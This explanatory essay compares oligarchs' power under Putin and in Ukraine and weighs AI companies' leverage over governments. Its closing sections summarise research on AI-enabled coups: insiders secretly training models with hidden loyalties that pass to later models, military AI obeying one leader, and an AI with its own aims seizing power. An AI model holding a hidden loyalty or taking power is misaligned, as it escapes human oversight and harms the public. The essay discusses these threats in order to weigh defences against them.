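Putin and the oligarchs reached an unpublished understanding that the government would leave the privatizations alone and the oligarchs would stay out of politics. Berezovsky and Vladimir Gusinsky, who owned influential television stations, soon lost them and left the country. Vladimir Potanin also faced an investigation, according to an article in *Foreign Affairs*, but he kept Norilsk Nickel, which he had acquired through loans for shares. Whether an owner kept his company evidently depended more on his later conduct than on how he had acquired it.

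Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of Yukos and probably the richest man in Russia, financed opposition parties and publicly criticized the government. The authorities arrested him in October 2003 and then broke up his company.

1. Tax officials claimed that Yukos had evaded taxes by booking its oil sales through firms in low-tax regions. With fines, their claims eventually came to about $28 billion.
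2. The government froze much of the company's property, which made it harder to pay.
3. In December 2004 the state auctioned Yuganskneftegaz, the main production unit, to collect the debt. The only bid came from Baikalfinansgrup, a two-week-old firm with $358 in capital. It offered $9.3 billion, which was between 37 and 49 percent of the unit's estimated value.
4. Rosneft, the state oil company, bought Baikalfinansgrup within days. It acquired most of the remaining assets after Yukos went bankrupt in 2006.

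In 1995, Khodorkovsky's bank bought Yukos through a little-known firm that faced no serious rival, and the state later used the same method to take it back.

Courts have disagreed about the motive. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of OAO Neftyanaya Kompaniya Yukos v. Russia* (2011), found that Russia had violated the company's rights to a fair trial and to its property, but did not find that Russia had brought the case against the company for a hidden purpose. *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'* (2025), by the Polish research institute OSW, calls the case politically motivated. In 2014, an arbitration tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay the former shareholders $50 billion. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last appeal in October 2025 (AP, 2025).

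With interest, Russia now owes them more than $65 billion. OSW lists two successes in collecting it, a plot of land in London and trademarks, including vodka brands, that sold for €1.6 million. The trademarks brought in about 3 cents for every $1,000 owed. Foreign courts could rule for the owners, but they couldn't return an oil company in Siberia.

### Why so few people objected

A ruler who takes a company from an unpopular owner runs little political risk. Denisova, Eller and colleagues (2007), in *Who Wants to Revise Privatization and Why?*, analyzed a survey of 28,000 people in 28 post-communist countries and found overwhelming support for revising privatization. According to *Institutions and support for market reforms*, respondents could choose to leave companies with their owners, make the owners pay what the assets were worth, return the companies to the state for good, or return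 them to the state and then resell them more openly. A majority chose a revision that would leave the companies in private hands. They objected more to these particular owners and how they had become rich than to private ownership.

The owners' past conduct also gave prosecutors ample material for cases. Other oil companies, including Sibneft, had used tax arrangements like those of Yukos. If nearly every owner has broken a rule, the government can choose whom to punish and still have a plausible case in court. And the oligarchs had done little to build independent courts while they had the influence to do so.

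### Why the oligarchs did not act together

The oligarchs would have been safer if they had defended one another. Guriev and Sonin use a model with two oligarchs and a ruler to explain why they might not do so. Each oligarch can either produce or try to take from the other. The numbers are illustrative, with the first oligarch's income given first.

| | Second oligarch takes | Second oligarch produces |
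|---|---|---|
| **First oligarch takes** | 6, 6 | 15, 2 |
| **First oligarch produces** | 2, 15 | 10, 10 |

Each owner earns more by taking, whatever the other does, so both take and end up with 6. Both would be better off if someone stopped them. If a ruler could do this at a cost of 2, the three would have 18 to share instead of 12.

A ruler whom either oligarch can remove alone is too weak to stop them from robbing each other. An oligarch who removes him and robs the other gets 15, so the ruler would have to leave each of them with 15. That requires 30, and together they produce only 20.

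A strong ruler, whom the oligarchs can remove only by acting together, can stop the stealing. But he needs only one oligarch's support to stay in power. He can leave that one with 6, which is what the oligarch would get if the ruler fell and the stealing resumed, and take all 10 from the other. After paying for protection, he keeps 12. Neither oligarch knows in advance which of them he will rob, so each can expect an average of 3, compared with 6 under a weak ruler. They therefore prefer the weak ruler, even though the three of them have less in total under him. With these numbers, they would choose a strong ruler only if they expected an oligarch, rather than the ruler, to dictate the terms more than half of the time.

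Once a strong ruler is in office, the two oligarchs can't remove him. If one moves against him, the ruler can offer the other a payoff of 7 to stay loyal, fund it with the rebel's property and still be better off. Guriev and Sonin show that some bribe of this kind will always work as long as protecting property makes the ruler and the two oligarchs richer overall.

The risk to each oligarch also depends on how many oligarchs there are and how many it takes to remove the ruler. If there are 22 and any two can remove him, he can safely rob only one, so each faces a risk of less than 5 percent. That risk may seem acceptable in exchange for order. But if he becomes so popular that it takes ten of them to remove him, he can rob nine. Many of the Russian oligarchs who supported Putin in 2000 may have taken a reasonable risk in backing a ruler who then grew much stronger.

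Khodorkovsky's arrest fits this account well. Sibneft, by then controlled by Berezovsky's former partner Roman Abramovich, had been merging with Yukos. Abramovich pulled out, and in 2005 he and his partners sold most of Sibneft to state-controlled Gazprom for about $13 billion. Cooperating left him far better off than joining Khodorkovsky's fight could have.

But Guriev and Sonin wrote after the destruction of Yukos, so the model's fit with that case is only weak evidence for it. One of its predictions fits Russia poorly. Because oligarchs can replace a weak ruler with a strong one but can't reverse the change, they should hesitate most where conditions change quickly, as in countries that depend on oil or metals. Russia is such a country, but it got a strong ruler anyway. Oligarchs also choose the ruler in the model, whereas in Russia Yeltsin picked Putin as his successor and voters then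 elected him.

### Seizures since 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the state began taking companies from owners who had stayed out of politics. The authorities seized private assets worth 3.1 trillion rubles in 2025 and another 980 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to a count by the law firm NSP reported in The Moscow Times. Prosecutors often relied on anticorruption suits.

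| | 2024 | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticorruption suits heard | 13 | 45 | 54 |
| Assets taken in them (billion rubles) | 155 | Almost 1,200 | About 745 |

The largest seizure was from Vadim Moshkovich, the founder of the agricultural company Rusagro. The Moscow Times' *Russia Confiscates $7.6Bln in Assets in Largest Nationalization Yet* (2026) reports that the state took 550 billion rubles' worth of his assets while he was in jail, where he had been since March 2025. He had been among the businessmen who met Putin on the day of the invasion. Konstantin Strukov, another billionaire, had received a state medal by Putin's decree before he lost his assets. Even the official who led the seizures lost his post when the prosecutor general dismissed him in July 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Prosecutor General Ousts Official Overseeing Wartime Corporate Asset Seizures*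 (2026).

The state is supposed to auction the assets it seizes to the highest bidder. But NV's *No one is safe* (2026), which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, cites a researcher's estimate that more than 90 percent end up with state corporations or Putin's longtime friends. As the economist Andrei Yakovlev put it, "the pie is shrinking" (quoted in Charter 97, 2026), so the groups closest to the Kremlin are trying to take what remains. This fits Guriev and Sonin's model, in which a strong ruler rewards some owners with the property of others. They assumed that he picks his victims at random, so even loyal owners can lose their property.

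It is less clear that the seizures are speeding up. NV reports that they made up 40 percent of the value of Russian mergers and acquisitions in 2026, compared with more than 20 percent in 2025. But by NSP's count, the amount seized from January to August 2026 was about half the amount seized in the same months of 2025. A partner at the firm attributed the drop to the state already having many of the large companies. The seizures' share of deals may have risen partly because private buyers have become more cautious.

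Most rich Russians have kept their money so far. The companies seized since the invasion of Ukraine were worth more than 7 trillion rubles, or about $84 billion, while Russia's billionaires together still have $695.5 billion. But they can no longer defend their wealth against the government, and that ability was a large part of what made them oligarchs.

### Ukraine's rival oligarchs

In Ukraine, no president managed to subdue the oligarchs in this way. In 2004 the government sold Kryvorizhstal, the country's largest steel mill, for $800 million to a group that included Rinat Akhmetov and President Leonid Kuchma's son-in-law, Viktor Pinchuk. Euromoney's *Ukraine* reports that three other companies had offered more, with U.S. Steel highest at $1.5 billion.

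That winter, mass protests against a rigged election brought Viktor Yushchenko to power. The sale's annulment took effect in June 2005, and in October the state auctioned the mill again. Mittal Steel won with a bid of $4.8 billion, six times the price in the first sale, RFE/RL reported. Two television channels showed the auction live, and a rival group led by the European steelmaker Arcelor pushed the price up by more than $1 billion, according to Dawn's *Mittal Steel buys Ukraine giant* (2005). Yushchenko said the sale had raised 20 percent more than all of Ukraine's earlier privatizations.

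Ukraine clearly lost $700 million on the first sale, because the best offer in 2004 was that much higher than the winning one. The rest of the $4 billion difference between the two sale prices may reflect the open auction, but also the rivalry between two giant steelmakers and changes in what buyers thought the mill could earn.

The Ukrainian state took the Kryvorizhstal steel mill from its owners, Pinchuk and Akhmetov, and sold it openly to a foreign company, whereas Russia's state oil company kept the best parts of Yukos. Pinchuk and Akhmetov stayed free to fight the decision to take the mill, and VOA's *Ukraine's Flagship Steel Mill Sells for $4.8 Billion* reports that they took their case to the European Court of Human Rights. Both remained among Ukraine's richest men, and no resale on a similar scale followed.

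Frequent changes of president may have helped Ukraine's oligarchs survive. Polishchuk and Syunyaev (2014) argue in *Ruling Elites' Rotation and Asset Ownership* that members of a ruling elite who own companies and expect to lose office have a reason to protect property rights, since their successors could otherwise take their companies. Ukraine had five elected presidents between 1994 and 2019, while Putin has never had to worry about a hostile successor.

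But rivalry among the oligarchs didn't give other Ukrainians reliable courts. The oligarchs kept their television stations and allies in parliament, and continued to use the state against each other, much as oligarchs do under a weak ruler in Guriev and Sonin's model. War later strengthened the government. In 2023 it detained Ihor Kolomoisky on suspicion of fraud, though his television channel had helped President Volodymyr Zelensky win office. Concentrated ownership gave the oligarchs political influence for about two decades in Ukraine and less than one in Russia. How long it lasted depended heavily on whether one person could take control of the state.

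### American executives and their president

Christopher Hartwell and Tricia Olsen argue more generally in *The Disposable Oligarchs* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) that rich people who help an autocrat gain power often regret it, because he soon needs them less than they need him. Hartwell's university, ZHAW, says the article treats the technology executives who stood with Donald Trump at his second inauguration as more than a passing political symbol. According to the University of Minnesota (2026), where Olsen teaches, the two want business leaders to help pull the United States back toward democracy.

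American owners have protections that Khodorkovsky lacked. A president can't choose the verdict in a tax case and has to leave office after two terms. The executives would put these protections at risk by helping a president escape the courts. The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller says that executives who campaign openly, as Elon Musk did for Trump in 2024, may become more vulnerable because the public can see them.

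Musk's quarrel with Trump in June 2025 showed how much each side could hurt the other. Trump suggested canceling the government's contracts with Musk's companies, and Tesla lost about $150 billion in market value in a day. Musk threatened to retire the SpaceX capsule that carried American astronauts to the International Space Station, then withdrew the threat within hours. The government kept using SpaceX because it had no good substitute, which gave Musk power that his fortune alone would not have given him.

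### Companies that governments can't replace

AI companies might become far harder to replace. Suppose a government uses one company's models to run its tax office, hospitals and air defenses. If switching to another supplier would cost $20 billion, the company can demand favors worth almost that much before the government is better off leaving. If a rival sells a similar system and switching would cost only $1 billion, the company can demand much less. On this view, the leading company's political power depends on how far ahead it is and how deeply governments have built its systems into their work.

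A company can also affect events by refusing a service. In 2022 Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend SpaceX's Starlink satellite coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. A private owner made a wartime decision that a government would normally make.

Rules may not help if the companies are already too strong. The economist Wim Naudé argues that the West increasingly resembles an oligarchy, and he expects that digital regulation won't protect democracy unless governments also break up that oligarchy. The AI industry's spending on elections and lobbying is consistent with his view, although the companies often want different things.

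### Governments that control force, chips and power

Governments can arrest people and require licenses, and no AI company has an army. AI also depends on equipment that is easy to find. A large data center uses as much electricity as a city, takes years to build and can't move abroad when the law changes. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. In 2025 the American government required Nvidia to get a license to sell one of its chips to China, and the company expected this to cost it up to $5.5 billion.

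China has gone further. In November 2020 its regulators stopped the financial technology company Ant Group from selling shares to the public two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticized them in a speech shortly before. The offering would have raised more than $34 billion, a record at the time. Ma's wealth and Ant's vast number of users did not protect it.

Seizing an AI company would still be harder than seizing an oil company. Yuganskneftegaz kept producing oil for Rosneft, but an AI company's best researchers could resign, as nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023. This protection would weaken if AI took over the research. A government could then seize the computers and trained models and keep improving the models without the staff, so owners who no longer depended on workers would be easier to replace themselves.

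Both views could be right in different countries. The United States and China can restrict companies that build AI on their territory. A small country that rents its AI from abroad has no data center to seize and may lose much more than the company does if the service stops. Such a country may also struggle to tell a foreign company's power from that of the government behind it.

People without capital wouldn't necessarily be better off if governments took control from owners. When Putin's government defeated the oligarchs, it did not give their companies to Russian workers. Control moved to a smaller group, and nobody remained who was rich and independent enough to oppose it.

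### Coups without soldiers

A ruler who controls companies still needs people to carry out orders. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this need and let a very small group seize control of a country.

The reasoning discussed in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) starts from how coups work without AI. People have to occupy buildings, arrest opponents and keep the electricity on, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building, but its officers refused, and the coup collapsed. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, each with a 90 percent chance of obeying. The chance that all of them obey is about 12 percent if they decide independently, but 90 percent if all 20 units are controlled by one AI system that is as likely to obey as a single commander.

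Davidson and his coauthors describe three ways AI could help a few people seize power. A head of state could insist on military AI that obeys him personally. People inside an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them, and that model could pass its hidden loyalty on to later models it helped build. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for planning, hacking and persuasion that nobody else could match. A president could use the first method against the rest of the state, while company insiders could use the other two against the government. On this argument, either owners or governments could win, but the winner would need far fewer allies than Putin or Yeltsin did.

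One good objection is that armed forces would have to trust AI with weapons and command before anyone could use it this way, and officers have strong reasons to resist a system that bypasses them. Another is that rival agencies and companies would have capable AI of their own. Developers could also train models to refuse illegal orders, as Davidson and his coauthors recommend. A model that reliably refused would be a better safeguard than a conscript who might obey out of fear. But whoever controls the training could remove the refusal from every copy at once, so someone outside that group has to be able to check that it is still there.

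According to a comment on the *AI-enabled coups* page of the forum LessWrong, people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it completely, because they would have few humans left to keep it under control. An AI with aims of its own could then take power for itself. This might deter careful plotters, but reckless ones would still put everyone at risk.

### What would show who has the upper hand

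Friendly relations between companies and governments reveal little about which side is in control. Russia's bankers looked very powerful in 1996, when Yeltsin needed their money and television stations, and the limits of their power became clear only when a stronger president turned on them. Disputes are better evidence, especially when each side has a lot to lose.

| What to watch | Evidence that companies dominate | Evidence that governments dominate |
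|---|---|---|
| A company refuses an important government demand | The government backs down because it can't replace the system | The company gives in, or the government switches suppliers and carries on |
| Large companies oppose a binding rule | Lawmakers drop it, or officials don't enforce it | Officials enforce it, if necessary by withholding chips, permits or electricity |
| A government takes over a company's systems | They soon fall behind because the staff have left | They keep working and improving |
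| Executives fall out with a head of state | The executives keep their companies and their influence | They lose their companies or stop speaking in public |

Judging the danger of a coup requires different evidence. The danger would grow if armed forces and police replaced human commanders with AI from a single supplier, or if a leader could change the system's instructions without anyone else's approval. Requiring several institutions to agree to such changes and letting outside experts test the models for hidden loyalties would reduce it.
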